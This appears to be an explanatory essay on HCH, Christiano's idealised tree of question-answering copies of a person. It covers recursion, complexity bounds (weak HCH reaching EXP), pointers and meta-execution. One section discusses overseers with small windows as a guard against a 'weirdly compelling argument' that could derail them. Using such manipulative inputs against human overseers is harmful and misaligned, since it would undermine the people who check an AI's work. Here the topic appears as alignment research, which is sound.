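# Whether a small context at each node limits what HCH can compute

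## What is HCH, and what exactly is limited at each node?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary question-answering system made up of many copies of one person. A copy who receives a question may answer it directly, or may put smaller questions to further copies, who can do the same, and then write an answer from their replies. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the system in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a January 2016 essay that he reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2018. He wanted to specify precisely the judgement a person would reach after reflecting on a question for as long as it deserved. HCH was the best specification he knew of, though he granted that it had "plenty of problems". Christiano also proposed iterated amplification, a training method in which a model repeatedly learns from a team of copies of its previous version. Researchers use HCH as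 an idealised picture of what such teams could achieve.

Each copy can read only a little text and think only for a short time before it returns an answer. People who have studied HCH disagree about how much these limits restrict what it can compute, partly because they use the same words for different limits.

### The definition and an example

Christiano defines HCH using a man called Hugh and a machine that answers questions. The machine answers each of Hugh's questions exactly as Hugh would if he were asked it and could use the machine himself. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary with which Christiano reported no major disagreement, Alex Zhu (2018) describes HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes who pass questions down and get the answers back instantly. A node is one of these people,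 working on one question.

None of this makes Hugh any smarter. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's essay, asked what anyone gains if the copy at the bottom answers alone and the copies above only pass the answer up. In that case, nobody gains anything. Any gain has to come from dividing the work, and another commenter, Vaniver, gave an example from mathematics.

Hugh cannot prove a conjecture, but he sees that it would follow from three lemmas, A, B and C, so he sends each one to the machine as a separate question. The copy of Hugh who receives A is stuck too, but would know how to proceed given Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa finds a direct proof and sends it back. Once the copy working on A has three results, each a proof, a disproof or a report of failure, he either writes a conclusion about A or tries a different split. Other copies do the same for B and C. Eventually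 Hugh either proves the conjecture from its lemmas or learns that this route has failed.

The copy who proved Aa never saw the conjecture and didn't need to. Messages went only between a node and the nodes it had created, so, as Vaniver noted, the tree might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times in different branches. Any answer sent up the tree also had to be short enough for the recipient to read. If the proof of Aa had been three hundred pages long, the copy working on A would have had to rely on a summary, or on a message saying only that Aa had been proved.

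### How the recursion ends

The splitting has to stop somewhere. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody in it does any thinking. Kennaway said in the same discussion that Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than the one in front of him, by some measure that cannot shrink forever.

Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, which describes a forerunner of HCH, illustrates this with chess. To find out whether White wins from some position, Hugh lists White's legal moves and asks, for each one, whether White wins from the resulting position. The copies below do the same for Black's replies. A copy who receives a position that is already checkmate reports the result. That copy has the same abilities as Hugh at the top, and can stop because the question has become easy. If the answers at the bottom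 are right, so are the answers one level up, and by induction so is the answer at the top.

In the same essay Christiano gives the general form. Let J be a function that takes a question and returns an answer, and let R[J] be the function that describes how Hugh would answer each question if he could call on J. The machine J satisfies the definition when J = R[J], that is, when Hugh with the machine's help gives the same answers as the machine. If each question Hugh passes to J is smaller than the one he is answering, this equation has a single solution. Hugh answers the smallest questions without calling J, those answers determine his answers to the next smallest questions, and so on.

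When a question can lead back to itself, the equation may have many solutions. If Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. If he always reverses the reply instead, neither fixed answer works, and the only solution is a machine that answers "yes" at random half the time. Christiano cites Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees at least one solution if J may answer at random. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the solution is unique or good.

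Circular questions can arise by accident. In chess, for example, positions can repeat, and a copy who forgets this may follow a line of play back to its starting point. Any verdict on that position then supports itself, even though the correct one is a draw. Christiano also considers an answer V worded so that whoever reads it replies with V to whatever they were working on. A tree in which every answer is V satisfies the equation. He thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because Hugh can answer some questions without help. When the commenter cousin_it raised a similar worry under the 2018 repost, Christiano agreed that circular questions allow a whole class of solutions, and said he would not count on a method magically finding a good one.

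The simple way to avoid circular questions is to make each subquestion smaller than the question it came from. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could attach to each question either a note of how many times it has been divided or the full chain of questions above it, so that a copy of him can notice a circle. A node that can read only a little could still read a counter, since one that counts down from a million needs only seven digits, but the chain gains an entry at every level and will eventually be too long to read.

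### Text, time and knowledge

"Limited context" can refer to the text a node sees, the time it has, or what it knew beforehand.

A node's window is the text it can see at one time, which consists of the question, its own notes and the answers it has received. In weak HCH, the system described so far, every message is plain text and has to fit in the window. Strong HCH also allows pointers, which are references that a node can pass on without reading what they refer to. Zhu warns that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak system, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one, so people can easily argue about HCH with different systems in mind.

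The time each person has is a separate limit from the size of their window. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gives himself a few days per question and lets questions and answers be files of up to a gigabyte. A gigabyte of plain English would take more than a year to read without sleep, so in that version he would run out of time long before he finished reading the file (though he could write a program to search it). A time limit therefore caps how much text a person can read, however large the window, but a small window doesn't limit how long they can think. A person with a window of a hundred words could think about them for a week.

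Background knowledge is what the copy at a node already knows before reading the question. It takes up no space in the window and can reduce how much the window needs to hold. To differentiate a function, a copy who knows calculus needs to see only the function, while one who doesn't also needs to see the rules and learn them within the time limit.

An exchange under Christiano's essay shows how easy it is to confuse the three. cousin_it asked what HCH could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels, which comes to about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. That objection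 is about time and background knowledge, and a larger context window would not answer it, because copies given a complete calculus textbook would still have only a day to learn from it. Zhu asks a similar question about how a tree of people without calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks it sounds hard for weak HCH. He suggests that in strong HCH the knowledge could build up in a memory shared by all the copies, with each contributing like an ant in a colony, though he admits to being somewhat confused about the details.

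The mathematical results concern a different limit. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proves that weak HCH can solve any problem in EXP, the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in some polynomial of the input's length. The nodes trace the computation backwards. To learn the computer's state at step *i*, a node asks about step *i* − 1, and a node asked about step 0 already knows the answer. The proof has to show that the questions stay short and each node's work stays manageable as inputs grow. Because the nodes only apply a fixed table of rules, which requires no knowledge of calculus, the proof is good evidence about small windows but provides none about cousin_it's objection.

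Experiments also differ in what they restrict. The research organisation Ought (2018) built Relay, an app in which people took turns changing a common workspace. Relay strictly limited each person's time, for example to ten minutes, but didn't require anyone to split the problem up. In a later experiment, Ought (2020) restricted the window by asking people to judge a claim while seeing only one step of the argument about it. Success under one of these restrictions would be weak evidence about the other.

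### Why anyone wants small windows

The reason to limit how much each node can read is safety. Zhu describes the fear that some input, such as a "weirdly compelling argument", might cause a group of well-meaning agents to "go insane" and behave unpredictably. HCH is especially vulnerable because its nodes are all the same person. An argument that fools one copy will probably fool the next, so second opinions help little, and a fooled copy keeps sending messages to others. A long text can easily contain such an argument. A simple question of a dozen words is much less likely to, and testers could try a fair share of the likely questions in advance. This is why people are interested in low-bandwidth overseers, who only ever see very small pieces of a task. But a window small enough to exclude long deceptive arguments also excludes long sound ones.

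### What "cannot compute" might mean

The claim that HCH cannot solve a problem may mean that nothing the nodes could do within their limits would produce the right answer. Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of the exact weight of Mars. Unless somebody in the tree knows the relevant measurements, or can collect them in the time allowed, no arrangement of subquestions will produce the number. The obstacle there is missing knowledge, but a small window can also rule out every strategy. If a question is longer than the window and messages must be plain text, nobody can put that question to the tree.

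A different complaint is that a strategy exists but the tree would be too large. In chess, Hugh's procedure of asking about every move is correct and easy for him to think of. But with thirty legal moves at each turn and a game of eighty turns, the tree has about 10^118 branches, too many for anyone ever to run.

Some problems also have a workable strategy that the people in the tree would never find. Christiano's example is a four-year-old who can consult a whole tree of four-year-olds. The child would still play terrible chess, although it could use the same procedure that works for Hugh. Christiano expects the child's considered judgement on political economy to be no better than its first reaction. He sees "a good chance" that adults with a few days per question are in a better position, because they know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the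 reply. He thinks adults with only a few seconds per question would also do badly. These are judgements about people, and Christiano does not claim to have proved them.

Hubinger's theorem shows that suitable instructions for the nodes exist. He writes the instructions himself, so the theorem doesn't show whether Hugh would have thought of them, and he places no limit on the number of nodes. The same is true of any proof of computational universality, the ability to run any program given enough nodes. Deliberative universality is a far stronger property. It means that, given enough nodes, the tree reaches answers as good as any amount of human reflection would, using strategies the nodes find for themselves. Proofs of computational universality therefore don't resolve cousin_it's doubts about people who have one day to learn calculus.

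## If every node sees only a little text, what can the whole tree compute?

If the number of nodes is unlimited, weak HCH can carry out very long computations even when every window is small. With windows of s bits, the tree can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in 2^O(s) steps. Here 2^O(s) means at most 2 raised to some fixed multiple of s, so the maximum length of the computation grows exponentially with the window size. In Hubinger's construction, about three extra characters per window allow computations a thousand times as long.

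Hubinger proved in July 2020 that the tree can compute this much. Counting the questions that fit in a node's window shows that it can compute no more. Computer scientists had worked out this counting argument decades earlier for a different kind of machine.

### Hubinger's assumptions

Hubinger set out his assumptions in an earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that the person H can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. A model M learns to imitate the answers H gives when H can consult M. Each consultation takes H only the time needed to write the question and read the reply, however much work the reply would take to produce.

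Hubinger also assumes that training can produce a model of unlimited power and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. At that optimum, M answers every question exactly as H would with M's help, which is the condition that defines HCH. A training scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly.

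In this proof, H's time limit bounds the size of the window. A person who works for polynomial time can read and write only polynomially many characters, so no message can be longer than that. The window therefore grows with the length of the problem, though far more slowly than the computation does.

### Asking about one square at a time

The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, what the machine writes on that square, whether the head moves one square left or right or stays in place, and which state the machine enters next.

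In the earlier post, Hubinger had every node receive the machine's whole tape. The node performed one step, sent the new tape to another copy, and passed the answer back up. This works as long as the tape fits in a message, so it reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But a machine that runs for exponentially many steps may fill an exponentially long tape, which would be too long for any node to read.

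His July follow-up gets round this by never sending the tape. Each node asks only about single squares, at an earlier moment in the computation. Every message carries the original problem and one of two requests:

- The *head question* for step i: after i steps, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under its head?
- The *square question* for step i and offset j: after i steps, what symbol is on the square j places to the right of the head? (A negative j means to the left.)

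Suppose a copy of Hugh receives the head question for step i. He asks three questions about step i − 1: the head question, the square question for the left-hand neighbour and the square question for the right-hand neighbour. He uses the state and the symbol to find the rule that the machine applied, which gives him the new state. The symbol now under the head is the left-hand neighbour's if the rule moved the head left, the right-hand neighbour's if it moved the head right, and the one the machine just wrote if the head stayed put.

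A copy who receives a square question first asks the head question for step i − 1 and looks up the head's move, h, which is −1, 0 or +1. The square that is now j places from the head was j + h places from it before. If j + h is not zero, the machine did not touch that square, so the copy asks for its symbol at step i − 1 and passes on the reply. If j + h is zero, the machine has just written on that square, so the copy reports the symbol that the rule put there.

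The copy can answer questions about step 0 without help, because he can work out how the tape looked at the start. To solve the original problem, the copy at the top calculates a number of steps by which the machine must have halted, then asks the head question for that step. He can safely ask about a step after the machine has halted, because the machine stays in its final state once it has accepted or rejected the input.

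These questions fit in a small context because the numbers in them are short. A machine for a problem in EXP may run for exponentially many steps, but a number that large has only polynomially many digits. The offset j changes by at most one for each step back in time, so it cannot exceed the number of steps. Each reply contains one state, one symbol, or both. A node therefore needs room for the problem, two numbers and a few short replies, and it only has to subtract one and look up a rule.

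### Three steps worked by hand

Take a machine with states A and B that starts in state A on a blank tape. It has three rules:

1. In state A on a blank square, write X, move right and enter state B.
2. In state B on a blank square, write X, move left and enter state A.
3. In state A on a square marked X, accept.

Someone who watched the whole tape would see this:

| After step | State | Head is on | Symbol under the head | Squares marked X |
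|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | square 0 | blank | none |
| 1 | B | square 1 | blank | 0 |
| 2 | A | square 0 | X | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | accept | square 0 | X | 0 and 1 |

No node in the tree sees this table. The top node asks the head question for step 3, and the copy who receives it asks what the machine looked like after step 2. That question goes to another copy, who needs the state and symbol after step 1 and the symbols on either side.

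The copy answering the head question for step 1 learns that the machine began in state A, on a blank square with blank neighbours. Under rule 1, the head moved right onto a blank square, so he replies "state B, blank".

Another copy gets the square question for step 1 and offset −1. He too learns that the machine began in state A on a blank square, so rule 1 wrote X there and moved the head one place to the right. That square is now on the head's left, so he replies "X". A third copy works out in the same way that the square on the right is blank.

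The copy handling step 2 now has "state B, blank", an X on the left and a blank on the right. Rule 2 applies and the head moves left onto the X, so he replies "state A, X". The copy handling step 3 finds rule 3 and reports that the machine accepts. The mark made in the first step decided the result, though no message contained more than two symbols of the tape.

This example exposes a mistake in Hubinger's published instructions. When asked about the square that the machine has just left, his node reports the symbol that was there before the step. Here it would reply "blank" instead of "X", the copy above would conclude that the machine was in state A on a blank square, and the tree would fail to report acceptance. His version also starts from a blank tape without explaining how the input gets there. Both problems are easy to fix. The node already knows which rule applied, so it can look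 up what the machine wrote. The input is part of every message, so a node asked about step 0 can read it from there. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) handles both correctly in a similar proof.

### Why the tree can do no more

Hubinger proved that weak HCH can do at least this much, but left open whether it can do more. It can't, because a small window allows only a limited number of different questions.

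A window of s bits can hold fewer than 2^(s+1) different strings, so the tree, however large, contains fewer than 2^(s+1) different questions. The copies of Hugh are all the same person and give the same answer to the same question. One computer can therefore replace the tree with a table that has one row per question.

At first every row is empty. The computer goes through the table repeatedly and, for each question, works out what Hugh would do, looking up the answers to his subquestions in other rows. If an answer he needs is missing, the computer leaves the row empty for now; otherwise it fills the row in. Questions that Hugh can answer unaided get their answers in the first pass, questions that depend only on those get theirs by the second, and so on. Each pass either fills at least one more row or changes nothing, in which case the table is finished.

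There are thus at most about 2^(s+1) passes through about 2^(s+1) rows, or about four million row visits with a ten-bit window. If Hugh follows fixed rules and keeps all his notes in the window, the notes can take at most 2^O(s) forms before one repeats, so he either finishes each visit within that many steps or never finishes. Multiplying the three quantities gives 2^O(s) steps in total, which is enough for one computer to solve any problem that the tree solves.

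This argument treats Hugh as a computation of modest size. If he knew a fact that no program could work out, the computer would have to consult him to fill in the table. The argument also assumes that the recursion ends. Rows for questions that lead back to themselves never get filled in, whereas a trained model would still give some answer to them.

When the window is polynomial in the length of the input, the upper limit is EXP, exactly the class that Hubinger reached from below.

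Both halves of the result have a classical counterpart. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied a machine that can split into several processes at any step. The processes work separately, and each reports acceptance or rejection to its parent and then disappears. Depending on its state, the parent accepts if any of its offspring accept or only if all of them do. Chandra and colleagues described this as a parallel machine "in which processes communicate only with their parent or offspring". This also describes weak HCH, except that a person in HCH can send back more than yes or no.

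They proved that such a machine with s bits of memory per process solves exactly the problems that an ordinary machine solves in 2^O(s) steps. To prove the upper bound, they filled in a table of labels much like the one above, with a special mark for results still unknown. For the other direction, they too asked which symbol stands at position j at time t. They wrote the machine's state into the tape beside the square under the head, so that four neighbouring symbols at time t − 1 determine each symbol at time t. Since offspring can report only a single bit, a process guesses those four symbols and then creates offspring to check each guess.

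### Recursion compared with a single context

Language models raise the same question in a practical form, because a model can attend to only so much text at once. The system that Yang and colleagues analyse is a language model with two special operations. A *call* pauses the model's current work and starts a copy of it on a subtask in a fresh context. A *return* ends the subtask and hands the answer back to the caller, discarding the reasoning behind it. This is weak HCH with a model in place of Hugh. (They also trained models to work this way on logic puzzles and small Go boards.)

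They prove five theorems about what such a system can solve when each context holds S tokens. In the table, TIME(S) is the set of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps proportional to S, and SPACE(S) is the set it can solve with memory proportional to S, however long it takes.

| How the model works | What it can solve with contexts of size S | If S is polynomial in the input's length | Theorems |
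|---|---|---|---|
| One context, nothing erased | At least TIME(S), at most roughly TIME(S²) | P | 2 |
| One context with summaries, or recursion to a fixed depth | SPACE(S) | PSPACE | 3 and 5 |
| Recursion to any depth | TIME(2^O(S)) | EXP | 1 and 4 |

A model that never erases anything uses up context with every token it writes. It has to stop when the context is full, so S limits the number of steps it can take.

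Summaries remove that limit. When the context is nearly full, the model replaces its contents with a short record of where the work stands and continues, and it can repeat this indefinitely. It still has to fit everything it needs to remember into one context, so it can't solve problems outside SPACE(S). Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single context can solve more, and neither can recursion to a fixed depth. To show that shallow recursion at least matches summaries, they use a stack of two contexts. The inner one runs the computation until it is nearly full and returns a summary of its state, and the outer one immediately uses that summary to start a new inner context.

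Deep recursion can compute more because the paused contexts also hold information. While the model works at the bottom of a stack of a million calls, the 999,999 contexts above it hold partial results. These paused contexts don't count toward the size of the active context. Yang and colleagues assume that they stay in ordinary storage until the model returns to them.

Theorems 4 and 5 give the upper limits. Theorem 4 uses the table-filling argument, and both theorems apply to a much wider family of systems than the simple one with calls and returns. The program around the model may give it tools, combine several models, edit their outputs and decide when to start a subtask. None of this lets the system solve a larger class of problems at the same context size, provided that the tools need no more than 2^O(S) steps and memory proportional to S. The theorems concern only what is possible at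 all, so a richer design may still save a great deal of time or make the right strategy easier to learn.

All five theorems require S to be at least n, the length of the input, because every subtask may need to consult the original problem. The problem therefore has to fit in the context alongside the step number and the tape position. Yang and colleagues warn that recursion can't make the context smaller than the text a call has to read. If the answer depends on one sentence in a book and the window holds a page, someone first has to get the right page into a window, and weak HCH provides no way to do that.

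Chandra and colleagues' theorem needs much less memory per process, only about log n bits, because the input sits on a separate tape that every process can read one symbol at a time. A process then needs room only for a position on that tape, which is a six-digit number for an input of a million characters. Pointers give HCH a similar way to reach text outside the window, and Hubinger's earlier post proves that strong HCH can solve every problem for which some program always halts with the right answer.

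### A window that never grows

All of these theorems let the window grow with the input, but a person's window is fixed. If Hugh can read only one page, the tree can receive only finitely many different questions, and a finite table could list all its answers. Strictly speaking, such a tree belongs to no interesting complexity class, because these classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit.

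The same is true of every laptop, and the table, though finite, is far too large for anyone to write out. A page of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet can hold 26^1000 different texts, or about 10^1415.

Suppose a page of 1,000 letters has 500 for the problem, 200 for the step number, 200 for the offset and 100 for replies. Using letters as digits, 200 of them can count up to about 10^283. A computer that had carried out a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. So for any problem that fits on half a page, the size of the window would not stop the tree from reproducing any computation that a physical machine could finish.

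The calculation assumes that Hugh knows the machine's rules by heart, or that they fit into the 500 letters together with the problem. It also doesn't cover problems that take 501 pages to state, such as finding the error in a long proof, because a fixed window limits the length of the question far more tightly than the length of the computation.

### The cost in nodes and in depth

Hubinger's construction uses an enormous number of nodes, mainly because copies in different branches ask the same questions. Even in the three-step example, the head question for step 3 takes 24 nodes, which answer only 12 different questions. Both counts include every question that Hubinger's instructions call for, even those whose answers turn out not to matter.

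For longer computations the gap becomes vast. Let A(i) be the number of nodes needed to answer the head question for step i, and B(i) the number needed for a square question at that step. A head question leads to one head question and two square questions about the previous step, and a square question leads to at most one of each. In the worst case, therefore:

A(i) = 1 + A(i−1) + 2B(i−1)

B(i) = 1 + A(i−1) + B(i−1)

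Both start at 1 for step 0, so the values of A are 1, 4, 11, 28, 69 and so on. (The example needs 24 nodes, not 28, because some of its square questions are about a square the machine has just written on, which saves a question.) We can find the long-run growth by supposing that A and B both grow by a factor g at each step and that A is r times B. For large values the 1s no longer matter, and the two equations become gr = r + 2 and g = r + 1. Substituting the second into the first gives r² = 2, so r is the square root of 2 and g is about 2.41.

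Each additional step of the machine thus multiplies the size of the tree by about 2.4. The factor is slightly smaller for some machines, such as one whose head moves right at every step, where the same kind of calculation gives about 2.25. Yang and colleagues use separate questions to track the head's position on the tape, and they find that the tree in their version can grow by up to a factor of 4 per step. Hubinger avoids those questions by measuring every position from the head. In both versions, the number of steps can be exponential in the window size, so the number of nodes can be doubly exponential.

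Sharing answers removes most of this work. If the system stores every answer and never computes it twice, the work depends only on the number of different questions. At k levels below the top head question, the offset must lie between −k and k, so that level has at most 2k + 1 different questions. Over a computation of T steps, the levels add up to at most (T + 1)² questions. For 100 steps that is 10,201 questions, compared with as many as 4 × 10^38 nodes in the unshared tree. Yang and colleagues point out that storing answers this way also reduces their system's running time from doubly exponential to exponential, though this isn't part of their basic model.

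Sharing does not make the tree any shallower. Answering a question about step T requires an answer about step T − 1, which requires one about step T − 2, so a computation of a billion steps needs a tree a billion levels deep. If each copy of Hugh took a minute, the answer would take about 1,900 years to reach the top, however many copies worked in parallel. HCH avoids this delay only because its definition makes every answer instant.

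For some problems, a cleverer strategy needs only a shallow tree. Chandra and colleagues describe a method for computations whose entire memory fits into one process. To check whether a machine gets from one arrangement of its tape to another in k steps, a process guesses the arrangement halfway through and has its offspring check each half in the same way. Each level halves the number of steps, so the depth, including the work of guessing, is roughly the square of the memory, even if the original computation lasts for exponentially many steps. Copies of Hugh could do the same by searching through the possible halfway points, but the tree would be very wide.

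The method fails when the computation needs much more memory than a window can hold. A single computer can work through any tree one branch at a time, storing only the windows on the path from the top node to the current one. For a tree D levels deep with windows of size S, this takes about D × S memory. So a tree with polynomial depth and polynomial windows can solve only problems in PSPACE. Solving every problem in EXP requires far deeper trees unless the two classes are equal, which hardly anyone expects.

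The same calculation limits what realistic versions of HCH can compute. cousin_it's tree had ten levels and about 1.1 billion copies. If each copy had a one-page window, one person could in principle do all their work with ten pages of notes, provided that they forgot everything else between questions and had three million years. A shallow tree is faster than one person, but it has very little more working memory than a single node.

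### An optimum that nobody can reach

Hubinger's assumptions do not count the storage or computation that the model M needs. An optimal M behaves like the completed table because it answers each question correctly in a single consultation. For an exponentially long computation, M would have to store or compute exponentially many answers.

A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* used this to object to the arguments that HCH and related schemes are safe. The commenter argued that nobody can build optimal versions of these schemes, because they would solve problems outside P and no machine we can build does that. The existing safety arguments are about those optimal versions, so they don't show that anything people could build would be safe. The best result for weak HCH was then PSPACE, so the objection had to assume that PSPACE is larger than P. With EXP in place of PSPACE,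 the objection doesn't need that assumption, because EXP is proven to be larger than P.

Another commenter, who was summarizing the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, replied that the class P was never meant literally. In these proofs it stands for what a person can do. On that reading, the first premise becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't solve, which is much less plausible. To show how badly P fits real people, the commenter said they could solve any instance of the logic problem SAT with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT in general is probably outside P, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem needs grows with the size of the input, whereas a person has a limited amount of time.

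The objector, however, had read the post as making a literal claim about P, and thought that an AI could give people at most a polynomial speed-up anyway. Hubinger answered that he had assumed whatever the proofs needed, and that readers could reasonably treat them as something like analogies that help them judge how powerful each proposal is in theory. He also broadly agreed that an argument about the optimum does not automatically carry over to a real model. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the schemes, though it means researchers must also find guarantees that hold away from the optimum. The newsletter writer compared the theorems to proofs that a learning algorithm would converge under ideal conditions. Nobody expects those conditions to hold exactly, but an algorithm that fails even under them deserves less trust.

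The objection matters less for the narrower question of how small windows limit the tree, because it applies to computations that take exponentially many steps, and no physical machine can finish those by any method once the input is large. If a computation takes a feasible number of steps T, the shared version of Hubinger's tree needs at most (T + 1)² answers. The proof relies on M only for the questions that the tree reaches, so M doesn't have to be optimal everywhere. Small windows therefore make a feasible computation longer, but not impossible.

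But M has to be right on almost all of those questions. A computation of 1,000 steps can involve about a million of them, and one wrong symbol may change the final verdict, so a model that is only close to optimal on average is not guaranteed to reach the right verdict.

The same difficulty arises in debate, a related scheme. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses a version of debate in which one model defends a claim by breaking it into parts and another estimates how likely the parts are to be true. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable in general. It asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample, and to look for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would be enough.

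### Nobody expects people to simulate Turing machines

The newsletter writer found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original proof for debate, because people who used HCH would not spend their time simulating Turing machines. In the proof for debate, two players narrow down a disagreement move by move, which is also how supporters of debate expect it to encourage honesty in practice.

Yang and colleagues give a second proof of Hubinger's result, using a strategy that an ordinary person would think of. Each node receives a complete position in a kind of game, asks who wins from each of the two positions that can follow, and combines the replies, as Hugh does for chess. This method can solve the same problems as the simulation, because for some games, including a version of Go on boards of any size, deciding who wins is as hard as any problem in EXP. A position fits easily in a window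 that grows with the board, but the tree is still far too large to run.

Games are unusually convenient, though, because their rules already determine how Hugh can divide the question. Another commenter pointed out that a problem is in P if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows how to find that algorithm. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but nobody could have written it before someone found the proof. The commenter also imagined engineers who ask an AI to calculate the efficiency of a new wind turbine. The AI might succeed without an exponential amount of computing, by inventing a better algorithm for solving the equations of airflow.

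The copies of Hugh are in the same position as the engineers. If Hugh already had the right algorithm, he would run it on a computer and wouldn't need the tree.

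## How can a node work on material larger than its window?

A node can work on material larger than its window if messages may contain pointers. Without them, nobody can give the tree a question longer than the window. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review that draws mainly on Christiano's work, gives the example of sorting a million-element list. Each person in the tree has fifteen minutes, but no way of dividing the work can help, because the first person never receives the list.

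A pointer is a short label that stands for a message. Suppose Hugh is multiplying 351 by 5,019 and asks a copy for "300 × [1]", where [1] stands for a message containing 5,019. The copy sees only the label. He can open it to read the message, or he can pass it on unread in a question of his own. The system keeps track of which message each label leads to, so [1] takes up three characters however long the message is.

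### Strong HCH: pointers to people

In weak HCH, a copy disappears once he has replied. Strong HCH lets Hugh keep a pointer to the copy and ask him follow-up questions. Hugh can also give the pointer to someone else, who can then consult the copy.

Ought explains the mechanism by treating the creation of a copy and the first message to him as separate steps. Hugh first gets a pointer, @1, to a copy who has seen nothing. When Hugh sends @1 a question, he receives an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the copy as he is after answering. @1 still points to the copy as he was before the question. Hugh can send @2 two different follow-up questions, and neither conversation affects the other.

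In Vaniver's example, a copy working on lemma A had to rely on a summary of the proof of Aa if that proof was three hundred pages long. In strong HCH, he can receive a pointer to the whole proof, open the page he doubts, and ask the copy who wrote it what a step means.

Pointers to people can also remove the window limit by accident. If a copy remembers every message he has received, then after a thousand one-page messages he has read a thousand pages, and Hugh could keep questioning him instead of using a tree. To keep windows small, the limit has to cover what a copy remembers from earlier messages as well as what he is reading now. A version staffed by real people would have this restriction anyway because, as Ought points out, nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume it several times. Ought's workaround is to save the written workspace and show it each time to a different worker,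 who knows only what it contains.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's meta-execution adds a level of indirection to strong HCH. In strong HCH, Hugh reads a question and decides what to do about it. In meta-execution, many copies of Hugh work out together what someone who received the question should do, and none of them has to read all of it. In Ought's example, one message describes the question as a first word followed by other words, with a pointer to each part. The pointer to the first word leads to another message, which describes that word as a first letter followed by other letters.

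The process starts with a message asking what an agent in state [1] should do after receiving input [2]. The copy who handles it sees this text and the two labels. He and all later copies have four operations available:

- *Look*: open a pointer and see the message behind it.
- *Spawn an agent*: create a fresh copy of Hugh and receive a pointer to him.
- *Send a message*: write some text to a copy, including pointers if useful, and see his reply.
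- *Reply*: finish the task by writing an answer to whoever asked.

Nobody can change a message once it exists. A copy who asks for list [1] in sorted order gets a pointer to a new list, [2], while [1] still points to the unsorted one. The two lists can share entries, so this doesn't have to involve much copying. Christiano chose this design because it gives each node one clear job, which is to return an accurate and helpful reply. If nodes could overwrite messages, each would need to know who else relied on a message and what they expected to find there. Hugh would have to know all those conventions from the start.

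A budget keeps the process finite. The system might give the first copy a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one, and a copy who sends a question must also give the recipient part of his remaining budget. The recipient returns whatever he doesn't use. A copy with nothing left has to reply at once, though he may reply that he ran out and needs more.

The final answer may consist mostly of pointers, so the system must convert it to text. It asks the copies for the first character of the answer, then for the first character of what remains, and so on. It identifies each character from its numerical code by asking questions as simple as whether a number is zero and whether it is odd. For example, the code for a capital M is 77. Halving it repeatedly and dropping any remainder gives 77, 38, 19, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The pattern of odd and even numbers identifies the code,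 and finding it takes fifteen yes-or-no questions. If a reply is neither "yes" nor "no", the system asks again.

This indirection has a safety purpose. Ought suggests that if reading some text in full would make a person malfunction, the copies may be able to avoid this by analysing it piece by piece. Christiano had the same hope but later concluded that meta-execution could not provide this protection on its own.

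### Finding the largest of a million numbers

Suppose a program has stored a million numbers as a tree of messages. Each message contains either a single number or the text "a list with first half [1] and second half [2]". Each copy of Hugh may see only three messages in total, counting the question he receives and the replies he gets. Two kinds of question are enough to find the largest number:

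- The *list question*: what is the largest number in [1]?
- The *comparison question*: which is larger, the largest number in [1] or the largest number in [2]?

A copy who receives a list question opens the pointer. If he finds a single number, he replies with it. If he finds a list with two halves, he puts their labels into a comparison question, sends it to a new copy and passes on the answer. By then he has seen the question, the description of the list and one reply.

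A copy who receives a comparison question sends one list question about each label, without opening anything himself, and replies with the larger of the two numbers he gets back. He too has seen three messages, the comparison question and the two replies.

Near the bottom of the tree, for example, a copy opens a list and finds labels for two halves. He doesn't know that each half is a single number, 17 in one and 4 in the other. He sends both labels to a second copy in a comparison question, and the second copy sends each label to a further copy. Those two copies open the labels and report 17 and 4, so the second copy sends 17 up the tree. If the neighbouring list produces 23, the copy who compares the two lists sends up 23. The copy who makes the last comparison also picks the larger of two numbers, without knowing that each is the largest of half a million.

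The stored list contains a million single numbers and 999,999 longer lists made by joining two halves. Each number and each longer list gets one list question, and each longer list also gets one comparison question, for a total of 2,999,998 nodes. The nodes open 1,999,999 pointers and send 2,999,997 messages, about five million operations in total. The longest path from top to bottom has only 41 nodes, because twenty halvings reduce a million numbers to one, each halving takes two nodes, and the last node opens a number.

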